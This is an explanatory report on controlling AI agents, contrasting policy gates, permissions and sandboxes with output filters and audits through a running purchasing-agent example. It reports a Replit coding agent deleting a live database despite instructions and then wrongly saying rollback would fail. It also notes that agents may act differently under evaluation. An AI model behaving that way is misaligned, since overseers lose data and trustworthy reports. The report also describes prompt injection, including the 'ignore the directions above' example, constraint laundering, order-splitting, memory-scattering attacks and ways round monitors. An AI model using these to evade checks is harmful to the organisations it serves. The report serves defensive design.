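# Architecture-level guardrails and outcome-based controls for AI agents

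## What AI agents do and where a control can sit

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write software and process invoices. An organisation can control an agent in two broad ways. Architecture-level guardrails are limits built into the system around the AI model that prevent some actions from running, whatever the model outputs. Outcome-based controls, such as output filters, test scores, audits and error rates, check what the agent has produced or caused. An organisation can use both, but they fail in different ways because of how agents work.

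### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. A chatbot typically runs the model once for each question and a person then decides what to do with the answer, whereas an agent runs the model many times. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

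Alenezi (2026) writes this cycle out as a short program in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*. In each round, the program assembles a context from the state of the task, stored memory and the applicable policies. The model reads the context and proposes a next step. Sometimes that step is a tool call, which is a request to an outside function, for example to send an email, query a database or pay an invoice. Other software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. If the model proposes no tool call, the loop ends with an answer. A cap on the number of rounds stops an agent that would otherwise never finish.

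Alenezi stresses that the model does not run the tool itself. The model only produces text that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Separate software has to turn that text into an action, and a developer can write that software to block the action.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, which also combine a model with tools but follow paths that developers fix in advance. Developers can therefore inspect every route a workflow might take. In an agent, the developer chooses the tools, but the model chooses the order and number of steps. This suits open-ended jobs but makes the agent's behavior much harder to predict.

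A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody relies on it, whereas an agent's wrong tool call may already have sent the email or moved the money. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It lists four other traits of agents: they plan, carry out intermediate steps without approval, change things outside themselves and adapt to the results. Mistakes can also feed into later steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) considers a chain of *n* agents that are each right 94.3% of the time. The whole chain is right with probability 0.943ⁿ, which is about 56% for ten agents. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no agent repairs another's mistake, so it illustrates the problem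 but does not forecast how any real system will perform.

### One order, from request to audit

Suppose a manufacturer hands its routine purchasing to an agent. The agent reads supplier emails, looks up stock and supplier records, and places orders through the company's purchasing system. Company rules require a manager to approve any order above €50,000 and the purchasing department to review any new supplier. Besanson (2026) works through a procurement case of this kind in *SARC*, which proposes an architecture for governing agents while they run.

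A production manager asks the agent to reorder pump seals before the stock runs out. The model receives this request along with the developer's standing instructions, called the prompt, where the company can state its two rules in plain words.

The model then drafts a plan to search the inbox for recent quotes, compare prices, check the supplier's record and place the order. The company can put a control here too, by having a person or a program review the plan. Anthropic says that Plan Mode, a feature of its coding product, lets the user edit and approve the whole plan before anything happens. But the model drafts the purchasing plan before it opens the quotes, so the reviewer can't yet tell whether the order will cross €50,000. Besanson points out that, more generally, a planner can be wrong about whether a rule applies, and the facts can change between the plan and the action.

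The agent now searches the inbox and finds a €62,000 quote from a supplier the company has used for years. It then proposes a tool call to create a purchase order for that supplier and amount. A policy gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows, denies or escalates each proposed tool call. Here, it can compare the amount with the threshold and hold the order until a manager decides.

A control can also sit behind the tool call, in the agent's permissions, which are the accounts, keys and network connections its software can use. The company can give the agent a purchasing account limited to €50,000 per order and leave larger orders to the manager's account. The purchasing system will then reject a larger order from the agent even if a bug in the gate lets it through.

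The manager approves, and the order goes through. The agent writes a confirmation to the supplier and a summary for the production manager. An output filter can screen both messages before they are sent and stop one that reveals, say, a competitor's price. It cannot stop the order, because the purchasing system has already accepted it. Weeks later, an auditor compares a sample of orders with the approvals on file. If an order lacks approval, the audit comes too late to prevent it, but the company can repair the process and perhaps persuade the supplier to cancel the order.

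### Telling the two kinds of control apart

Two questions sort these controls: where does the control act, and can the model's output defeat it?

| Place | Control in the purchasing example | Can the model's output defeat it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | States both rules in words | Yes, whenever the model fails to follow them | Neither |
| Plan | A person reviews the intended steps | Yes, if later tool calls can depart from the plan | Outcome-based, unless software holds the agent to the approved plan |
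| Tool call | Holds orders above €50,000 | No, provided every order passes through the gate | Architecture-level guardrail |
| Permissions | Caps the agent's purchasing account | No, for orders through that account | Architecture-level guardrail |
| Output | Screens messages before they leave | Sometimes, by a change of wording | Outcome-based |
| Later audit | Compares orders with approvals | Not if other software keeps the records, but the order has already gone through | Outcome-based |

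The output filter, like the policy gate, runs outside the model and can block something. But the filter evaluates the content of a message, so it may block a disclosure in one wording and allow it in another. The policy gate checks the amount in the tool call, which is the same amount the purchasing system will act on. If the model writes €49,000 instead of €62,000, the gate lets the call through, but the company then orders only €49,000 worth of goods, which is below the threshold.

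An architecture-level guardrail still covers only the routes where someone has installed it. If the purchasing agent can also send email freely, it might write to the supplier, "We accept your quote", and perhaps commit the company to €62,000 without using the order tool. Besanson ranks the places for a rule by how hard they are to bypass in this way. A rule in the prompt is weak. A rule in the code of the agent's own control loop is of medium strength, because the agent may find another path. A rule inside the tool is strong, because the agent cannot get round a tool that rejects its request. Enforcement entirely outside the agent's process, for instance in the company's network or account system, is strongest.

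A prompt instruction is not an outcome-based control, because it does not check anything the agent has produced. It is also not an architecture-level guardrail, because it works only through the model. If the model outputs an order for €62,000 despite the instruction, the instruction cannot stop it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it is able to do, and puts prompts and training among the measures that shape only what an agent "tends to do". Such measures are still useful, because a model given the threshold will propose fewer orders that the gate has to hold, which saves the managers' time. But if a rule that the company must never break is left in the prompt alone, Besanson considers it "an aspiration" rather than a constraint.

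The word "guardrail" is often used much more loosely. Many vendors and developers use it for output filters. Anthropic uses it for a second model that screens users' requests for inappropriate content, and Besanson uses "prompt guardrails" for instructions to the model. A buyer who is told that an agent "has guardrails" therefore learns very little, and should ask which software enforces them and what happens when the model ignores its instructions. Neither "architecture-level guardrail" nor "outcome-based control" is a legal category, and Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act does not even define "agent", so a control's label does not determine whether it meets a legal duty.

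### Prompt injection

A model can break a rule in its prompt by mistake or because someone else's text has steered it. In prompt injection, the agent reads material such as a web page or an email, and the model follows text in it as if it were an instruction.

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), the blog post that gave the problem its name, describes a harmless early example. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the directions above it and translate the sentence as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 returned that phrase.

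The trick works because the developer's instructions and the outside material reach the model in one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Developers can label the parts, but Bhattarai and Vu observe that the labels are also tokens, and an attacker can copy them. Training a model to give the developer's text more weight lowers the rate of successful attacks, but the model still has no reliable way to check where a passage came from, because nothing in the stream proves its origin.

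A supplier's email therefore enters the purchasing agent's context alongside the company's two rules, and anyone who can write to the inbox can add text that competes with the prompt. That text cannot change the limit on the purchasing account, because the purchasing system applies the limit without relying on the model.

### Where the ideas come from

Engineers were placing checks outside software they did not trust long before language models existed. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a legitimate user would write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The monitor had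 to be tamper-proof, check every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel found that commercial systems failed these demanding standards. One operating system, GCOS III, suspended its memory checks during much of the work it did for users' programs. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse in full. The panel also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into a system to test it. Every known attempt had succeeded, but Anderson argued that even a failed attack would leave the system's security unknown, because the team might have missed a flaw. Likewise, an agent that has passed every test so far may still have flaws that the tests missed.

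*SARC* and Bhattarai and Vu's design both apply the reference monitor to agents, treating the language model as the untrusted program. In the latter, the model proposes an action in a fixed format, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a separate component executes it. A language model would be a poor monitor by Anderson's standards because the text it reads can influence its output and nobody can test its behaviour completely.

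The other precursor is the fix for SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Carelessly written websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command, so a visitor could type a fragment of SQL and the database would run it. The fix, called a parameterised query, keeps the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database treats that text only as data, whatever it contains.

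Security specialists disagree about how far this precedent helps. Bhattarai and Vu put prompt injection in the same class of vulnerability and argue that the remedy must again be architectural. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database can treat commands and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. David C fears that people who expect a similar cure will underestimate the remaining risk.

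The two positions overlap. David C also wants safeguards that contain no language model and that constrain what the system can do, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training alone cannot make the separation reliable inside the model. Their guarantee covers only authorisation. Injected text may still change what the model suggests, but it cannot make the system carry out an action that the checker denies. The guarantee does not cover harm through permitted actions. For example, a misleading email might persuade the purchasing agent to order €49,000 worth of unneeded seals from a supplier the company already uses. That order breaks neither of the company's rules, so the gate and the account ceiling would both allow it, and the company would have to find the mistake by checking what the agent had bought.

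## Rules that check each action before it runs

A policy gate can stop the €49,000 order only if someone has written a rule against it, so the wording of the rules matters as much as the code that applies them.

### From proposal to execution

Bhattarai and Vu first list every type of action the agent can request. Their sample list, for a research assistant, has six entries: search for documents, read one, summarise one, write to memory, send an email, and remove the confidentiality marking from a piece of data. Each entry has fixed fields, and each field accepts only one kind of value. The purchasing agent's list might include an order action with one field for the supplier's number and another for the amount in euros.

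The model proposes an action by filling in one of these forms. A parser, which is a small program that checks the format, rejects any action that is missing from the list. Then code that contains no language model decides. It computes an authorisation function:

σ : A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

A is the list of action types, T covers the values in the fields, and Context is what the system knows about the situation, such as the user's identity and the current session. The function is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same answer. It returns "deny" for a €62,000 order with no approval on file, and "allow" for the same order if the manager's approval is on file. The tone of the supplier's email doesn't affect the answer because the email is not an input.

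If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the form into a command to the purchasing system. The model never writes that command, so it cannot add anything that the form has no field for.

Bhattarai and Vu state the result as a theorem. If developers implement the authorisation function correctly, no sequence of model outputs can make the system execute an action that is missing from the list or that the function denies. "Correctly" means that the function is deterministic, contains no language model and sits on every path to a tool. The theorem follows almost immediately from these conditions, but meeting them is difficult. A bug in the adapter might order a different amount from the one the gate approved, and a forgotten script with its own key to the purchasing system would bypass the gate. The gate also needs reliable context. If its only evidence of the manager's approval is the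 model's own report, an injected email can supply a false approval along with the order. The parser, the rule checker, the adapters and the log should therefore all be small enough to audit.

The theorem covers only authorisation, not overall safety. Bhattarai and Vu concede that nobody can always decide whether an arbitrary action is safe, and they relate this limit to the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every program whether it will stop. A gate avoids the difficulty because it checks only whether an action breaks a stated rule. Bhattarai and Vu recommend conservative rules with explicit exceptions, and accept that the gate will sometimes block legitimate work. They aim to keep wrongful blocks below 5% and reduce task success by less than 10%, but they don't report measurements of either.

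### The €50,000 rule in five fields

Many companies already write access rules for ordinary software as machine-readable files, which a general-purpose engine such as Open Policy Agent evaluates. This practice, called policy as code, keeps thresholds outside the agent's program, so staff can change them without rebuilding the agent. The engine can check whether an amount exceeds €50,000, but Besanson points out that the company must still decide which condition to test, when to test it in the agent's loop, and what should happen next. The SARC format requires whoever writes a rule to specify these decisions in five fields.

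The source is the law, contract or policy behind the rule, and the class states how strictly the rule binds. The condition is a test that code can run on the proposed action and the state of the system. The check field fixes where that test runs, and the response fixes what follows. Besanson's sample specification for a purchasing agent contains four rules:

| Source | Class | Condition | Check | Response |
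|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Escalation | Order of €50,000 or more | Before the action | Hold for a manager; deny after 10 minutes without an answer |
| EU AI Act, cybersecurity | Hard | Supplier has a verified identity and matches no sanctions list | Inside the order tool | Block if the condition fails |
| Finance policy | Soft | Spending over 24 hours stays within €500,000 | After the action | Slow down further orders from €475,000 |
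| Purchasing contract | Escalation | Supplier is new or has under 90 days' history | Before the action | Hold for the supplier team; deny after 4 hours without an answer |

In formal notation, the condition of the first rule is:

tool(a) = create_po ∧ amount(a) ≥ 50,000

Here, *a* is the proposed action, create_po is the purchasing system's order function, and ∧ means "and". The manufacturer in the running example would name its purchasing policy as the source, since the threshold comes from there.

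A rule's class determines what the system may trade off. The agent must never break a hard rule. It may break a soft rule for a stated penalty, here a delay to its next orders. An escalation rule passes the decision to a person.

Besanson shows why a very large penalty in an agent's objective cannot replace a hard rule. Suppose a risky action earns a gain G if all goes well but, with probability ε, breaks the rule and incurs a penalty M. Its expected value, (1 − ε)G − εM, is higher than that of a safe action worth nothing whenever ε < G/(G + M). A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. With a gain of €10,000 and a penalty of €1 million, an agent that maximises expected value takes the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below about 1%.

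Sorting rules into classes takes some judgement. Besanson classes the €50,000 rule as an escalation rule in the specification but as a hard rule in a simulated comparison of control methods. A company can reconcile the two with a hard rule that denies any large order without a recorded approval and an escalation rule that sends an unapproved order to a manager.

SARC has four enforcement points. The Pre-Action Gate is a policy gate in the sense used so far. The Action-Time Monitor watches a tool while it runs and can interrupt it, for instance when a long job exhausts its budget. The Post-Action Auditor compares the state of the system before and after an action, so it can prevent the next action but not the one it audits. The Escalation Router sends a held action to the right person and returns the decision. If the manager changes the order, the new version goes through the gate again.

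Hard rules should be checked at the gate, or by the monitor if the action unfolds gradually. Soft rules can be checked later, by the monitor or the auditor, when the action's actual drawbacks are visible. An escalation rule should be checked at the gate if the proposal alone shows that a person is needed, and by the auditor if only the result can show it.

### Four layers that can hold a rule

The author of a rule also has to choose which part of the software will hold it. Besanson's four layers, from the easiest to bypass to the hardest, would hold the €50,000 rule as follows:

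| Layer | Form of the rule | How an order could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence in the model's instructions | The model overlooks the sentence or follows an injected email instead |
| Orchestration code, which runs the agent's loop | A test before the loop calls the order tool | The agent reaches the purchasing system through another tool |
| Tool | A test inside the order function | A different tool can also commit the company to a purchase |
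| External policy layer | A limit in the company's network or account system | Somebody has set the limit wrongly, or the order travels by a channel outside it |

Besanson accepts that low-stakes preferences such as tone can go in the prompt. A company can put a stricter rule in several layers at once.

A purchasing agent that may not order from a supplier can also get around that rule by passing the job to a second agent that isn't bound by it. Besanson calls this "constraint laundering" and requires the second agent to inherit the first one's rules. Sometimes the second agent lacks facts that a rule needs, such as the department's total spending. Of the agents that have those facts, the one closest to the action must then run the check.

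### Rules that depend on history

If the agent splits the €62,000 order into two orders of €31,000, a test that checks only the amount of each order allows both. To catch the split, a rule has to include the agent's earlier orders, as the 24-hour spending rule does. Other rules depend on sequence, such as a rule that an approval must come before the payment it covers.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for such rules. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a database language that derives new facts from known ones. One short example is:

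Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". FORGE therefore denies action *a* if it calls a protected service and no approval is present. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action.

Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets them follow a chain of influence of any length. Palumbo and colleagues applied such a rule to Copilot Chat, a coding assistant from Microsoft. The rule stops the assistant from publishing code unless every edit has been followed by a passing security scan. In their demonstration, the assistant wrote a search function that was open to SQL injection but passed its ordinary tests. FORGE blocked publication and told the assistant to run the scan, which found the flaw. The assistant repaired the code and published it after it passed the scans. FORGE would have allowed publication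 if the scanner had missed the flaw.

The team also tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 1,968 attempts with FORGE and 1,968 without it, always with the company's rules in their prompts. FORGE denied 246 tool calls, yet the share of successful attempts rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. Blocking a call can help because FORGE returns an explanation of what was wrong, which the agent can use to correct itself. Of the 68 airline attempts that included a denial, 52 still succeeded. However, Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

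The benchmark mainly grades the final state of the company's database, so these scores do not measure whether agents followed the rules. In 17 of the shop attempts without FORGE, agents broke the rules by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, yet 13 of those attempts received full marks.

In a test with a multi-agent system for drug safety, agents were required to get a supervisor's approval before querying drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. Over 15 trials without FORGE, they made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE they made none. The system reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. FORGE lengthened the average trial from 59 to 67 seconds, mostly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again. The check itself is fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in the airline tests.

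FORGE interfered with ordinary tasks much more on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that already had a simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter set of rules in the same monitor reduced completion to 33.2% and stopped only slightly more attacks. Both sets ran on the same engine, so the difference comes from the rules.

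FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it receives describe events accurately. An unnecessary link between events may cause FORGE to block an action needlessly, while a missing link can hide the event that a rule was meant to catch. The guarantee does not cover channels that developers have not connected to FORGE, such as a raw network connection.

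### Rules that impose duties

Some rules allow an action but create a duty to do something afterwards. For example, a company may let an agent install software on condition that somebody then informs the head of security. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that popular policy engines such as Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar have no way to express such duties. They propose AgenticRei, a system based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty.

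AgenticRei has four kinds of rule. Permissions and prohibitions allow or block actions, as in an ordinary gate. An obligation attaches a duty to a permitted action, and a dispensation waives that duty in stated circumstances. In its payments example, a prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments on its own. A permission lets it pay if it presents an approval from the treasury, and an obligation then requires a report to the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report for certain exempt recipients.

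The prohibition and the permission both apply to an approved high-value payment. In AgenticRei, the policy's author writes a separate priority rule to determine which takes precedence. In Cedar, the prohibition always does. AgenticRei denies an action if no rule permits it or if the engine itself fails.

The conditions can also refer to categories. For example, a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once the organisation classifies them as such, without anyone editing the ban. This saves work, but a mistake in the classification also changes what the ban covers.

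Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that reaches each decision in under 10 milliseconds, although it only simulates verifying approvals. Its guarantee is also weaker for duties than for prohibitions. The system can block a forbidden payment, but it cannot make the agent file a required report. When it permits a payment, it can register the duty to report, and it then tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the report is late. This part of the system is therefore an outcome-based control. A company that cannot tolerate a missed duty can have ordinary code file the report, or require the filing before the payment.

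### Rules that code cannot decide

Code can apply a rule only if somebody can state its condition precisely. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, classifies rules by how precise they are and, separately, by how reliably they are enforced. Code can enforce a strict rule, such as a list of forbidden words, every time, while a trained model can enforce a fuzzy rule, such as "prevent hateful speech", only with some errors. Both pairings are reasonable, but Baracaldo objects when an organisation has a strict rule and merely asks the model to follow it, which the paper calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a live database despite clear instructions to make no changes. A ban on deleting data is a strict rule, and access controls on the database could have enforced it.

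FORGE can combine rules that code can check with rules that need a language model's judgement. Palumbo and colleagues set up a personal assistant that may tell its user's manager when the user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. No list of words captures every possible reason, so the rule calls a language model to judge the draft reply. The check rejected the first draft, which mentioned doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. The second draft gave only times. A cleverly worded reply could still get past the check, so this rule is only as reliable as the model it calls. Another rule in the same system lets a client see project data only after a vice-president approves, which code can check by looking for the recorded approval.

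Besanson advises against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable, because the answer is slow and as unpredictable as the behaviour it is supposed to limit. FragFuse, an attack Baracaldo describes, supports the concern about reliability. It scatters pieces of a forbidden instruction through an agent's memory, and it defeated all three model-based checking systems its developers tried it on.

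Sometimes a company can turn part of a fuzzy rule into a strict one. "Buy only what the factory needs" is fuzzy, but the manufacturer could cap each order of seals at three months' normal use. The gate would then stop any order above the cap, but not an unnecessary order within it.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A gate applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. For example, the company's rule covers orders "above €50,000", but the condition in the SARC specification also holds an order of exactly €50,000. That mistake takes up a minute of a manager's time, but other mistakes matter more.

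FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. The condition accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant conversation and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's "yes" to one change could satisfy the check for another. Palumbo and colleagues caught a different gap in their AgentDojo rules. One rule denied certain messages if any recipient was untrusted, but it did not cover messages with an empty recipient field, so they added a second rule to deny those.

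A check that runs before each action can enforce only the rules that someone has translated into code. The airline's written policy requires agents to make one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version omitted this rule. Agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of their tool-using turns without FORGE and in 34.0% with it.

The payments example from Joshi and colleagues also differs from its description. In the text, a report is required only for payments above a reporting threshold, but the sample code has no threshold. It requires a report for any payment the treasury has approved, unless the recipient is exempt. On its own, the sample also never permits ordinary small payments, so the default would deny them. The example is only an illustration, but a company that copied the code would get this behavior.

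Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo imagines one rule that bars an agent from sending email and another that requires it to alert an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Software can find some contradictions in advance if the rules are in a formal language, but people still have to decide which rule should take priority.

A language model can help translate written policies into code, provided somebody checks the result before the gate uses it. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the written text. Besanson would also give each rule an owner, an approval record, a start date and a history of changes. Without these, the manufacturer could lower its threshold to €30,000 without anyone updating the condition, and the gate would keep approving €45,000 orders while its log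 showed no violations.

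## Permissions, identities and sandboxes

When a policy gate has a wrong or missing rule, the agent can do whatever its accounts allow, so the possible loss depends on those accounts. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies, advises organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and time periods required.

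### Setting up the purchasing agent

The purchasing agent has to read quotes, look up stock and suppliers, place orders and confirm them. The manufacturer could give it this access:

| System | Access | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and supplier records | Read-only endpoint | No bank details |
| Incoming email | Reads the quotes inbox | No other mailbox |
| Outgoing email | Sends a standard order confirmation | Only for an existing order, to the address on file |
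| Purchasing system | Places orders with approved suppliers | €50,000 a week with each supplier, in one order or several; €200,000 a week in total |
| User permissions and logs | None | Other software writes the log |

The endpoint for supplier records, which is the address where the system accepts requests for them, is read-only, so an injected instruction to edit a record cannot succeed there. The agent cannot use the email tool to accept a quote informally, because the model supplies only an order number and ordinary code fills in the rest of the email.

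The weekly cap for each supplier also applies to large orders split into smaller ones, because the purchasing system rejects any order that would take that supplier's total for the week above €50,000. With 40 approved suppliers, that cap alone would allow €2 million of orders a week, so the account also needs a cap on total weekly spending. The company can calculate the maximum weekly spending from the account settings without predicting what the model will do. A limit on steps and running time, such as 60 tool calls and half an hour per request, stops an agent that keeps trying new routes after a rejection.

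The agent should also have its own login. If it uses a manager's, it can do everything the manager can, perhaps including approving orders, and the records attribute its actions to the manager. The six agencies advise developers to give each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a registry of those identities and refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. It can then shut off one agent without locking out a person or another agent.

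A credential is a key or token that software uses to prove what it is allowed to do. A thief can use a permanent key until somebody notices and cancels it, whereas a credential for one action is of little use to anyone else. After the gate allows an order, a separate service can issue a token that names the supplier and amount, expires after five minutes and works once. The adapter that sends the order holds the token, so the model never receives it.

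The six agencies recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. They also want the system to check authority at every request, because permission granted at start-up may be out of date. If the purchasing department suspends a supplier at noon, an agent whose permission was last checked at nine would still be able to place an order with that supplier in the afternoon.

Quotes arrive as attachments, and the agent may have to run code to compare them. It can do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds no permanent keys and connects to the outside only through the tools in the table. An attacker who takes over the sandbox with a malicious attachment can still misuse those tools within their limits, but can't steal permanent keys or connect directly to the company's other machines. The logs should also be kept out of reach so that the attacker can't erase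 the evidence.

The company should also prefer operations that it can undo. For example, the purchasing system could hold the agent's orders until five o'clock before sending them to suppliers. A buyer would then have until five to notice and cancel the €49,000 order of unneeded seals, which every permission in the table allows. After that, cancellation would depend on the supplier. However, the delay might make an urgent order miss the day's last delivery.

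### The confused deputy

An agent with carefully chosen permissions may still use them for the wrong person. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's machines. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. That person isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. This is the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

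In the agencies' procurement example, a company gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted identity taking each action, which delays detection. Giving the agent its own identity does not solve this problem, because the agent did take those actions.

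A stronger check takes in everyone who passed the request along. Let A(u) be the set of actions that the person who starts a request may take, and A(1) to A(n) the sets for the agents that handle it in turn. The system then allows only the actions in

E = A(u) ∩ A(1) ∩ … ∩ A(n)

where ∩ picks out what the sets have in common. Adding an agent to the chain can shrink E but never enlarge it. Besanson's rule against constraint laundering works in a similar way for prohibitions, which a second agent inherits from the first.

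Suppose a warehouse clerk receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. The clerk asks an assistant agent to order €20,000 worth of seals and to replace the supplier's bank details with those in the email. The assistant passes the request to a purchasing agent, which passes it to a finance agent to reserve the money and update the bank details.

| | Read supplier records | Commit spending up to | Change bank details |
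|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | €2,000 | No |
| Assistant agent | Yes | €10,000 | No |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | €50,000 | No |
| Finance agent | Yes | €100,000 | Yes |
| Intersection | Yes | €2,000 | No |

If the finance system checks only the finance agent's rights, it accepts both changes. If it checks the intersection of the agent's and the clerk's rights, it rejects both, because the clerk can commit only €2,000 and only the finance agent may change bank details.

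The intersection also blocks some legitimate work. A finance employee who may change bank details cannot do so through the assistant and has to use the finance agent directly. The company could widen the assistant's rights, but then whenever a finance employee used the assistant, instructions injected through an email might cause it to change bank details.

The calculation needs a trustworthy record of the chain. Ordinary software has to pass on each participant's identity in a signed form, because a model's message that "the finance director has approved this" is not proof of approval. The six agencies recommend recording each grant of authority with an expiry time and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. An agent that runs on a schedule has no user at the start of its chain, so the company must decide whose authority it acts under.

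Intersecting authority does not prevent every misuse. If a manager who may spend €50,000 sends the purchasing agent to an inbox that contains an injected instruction to place a €49,000 order, everyone in the chain has the right to place that order. The attacker who wrote the instruction is not in the chain, so the permission check does not cover the attacker's lack of authority.

### Why the six agencies put containment first

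The Directorate published the guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia and these four countries.

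The six agencies sort the dangers into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or an attacker impersonates it. Design and configuration risks come from how people set up the system, such as connecting an outside component without reviewing its permissions. Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts. For example, an agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools, where one agent can make up an answer that the next agent treats as fact. Accountability risks arise when scattered logs and long chains of decisions make it hard to tell which component caused an error.

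The categories overlap. In the procurement example, excessive privilege allows the fraud and a misleading log hides it. All the agencies' worked examples are hypothetical, and the guidance does not measure how often such failures occur or how much each control reduces them.

They advise assigning privileges carefully at the start and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends, to avoid "scope creep", in which an agent collects more access than its function requires. They also suggest introducing agents in phases. The manufacturer could begin with an agent that only reads quotes and drafts orders for a buyer to place, then let it place orders of up to €5,000, and raise the limit only if the results justify it.

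The six agencies recommend containment because testing is unreliable. They point out that the results of current evaluations can change with small differences in wording, that the tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They conclude that reliable validation is nearly impossible. Until methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company that follows this advice would accept the five o'clock hold on orders even if the agent had made no mistakes in testing.

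The guidance is less consistent about which tasks to give agents. Its introduction advises using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but later pages recommend that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions. The introduction's advice probably rules out an agent that can spend €200,000 a week, but could allow one that only drafts orders.

### Replit's shared database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his production database, which held live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself.

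Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration that used real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

According to heise online, Replit was then using the same database for previews, testing and production. The agent needed write access to build and test the app, so it could also change the live data. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his approval, which is what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, but the database still accepted its commands.

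Masad promised automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* later reported that the separation had reached beta testing. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent works on the development database and reads live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as removing a column, reach production only when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval.

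The new design relies on a permission instead of an instruction, but a user can still approve a destructive change. For instance, Replit warns that a column's data will be lost if a user renames the column and does not confirm the rename when publishing. The documented restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages. A user whose app stores live data with another company should restrict that account separately.

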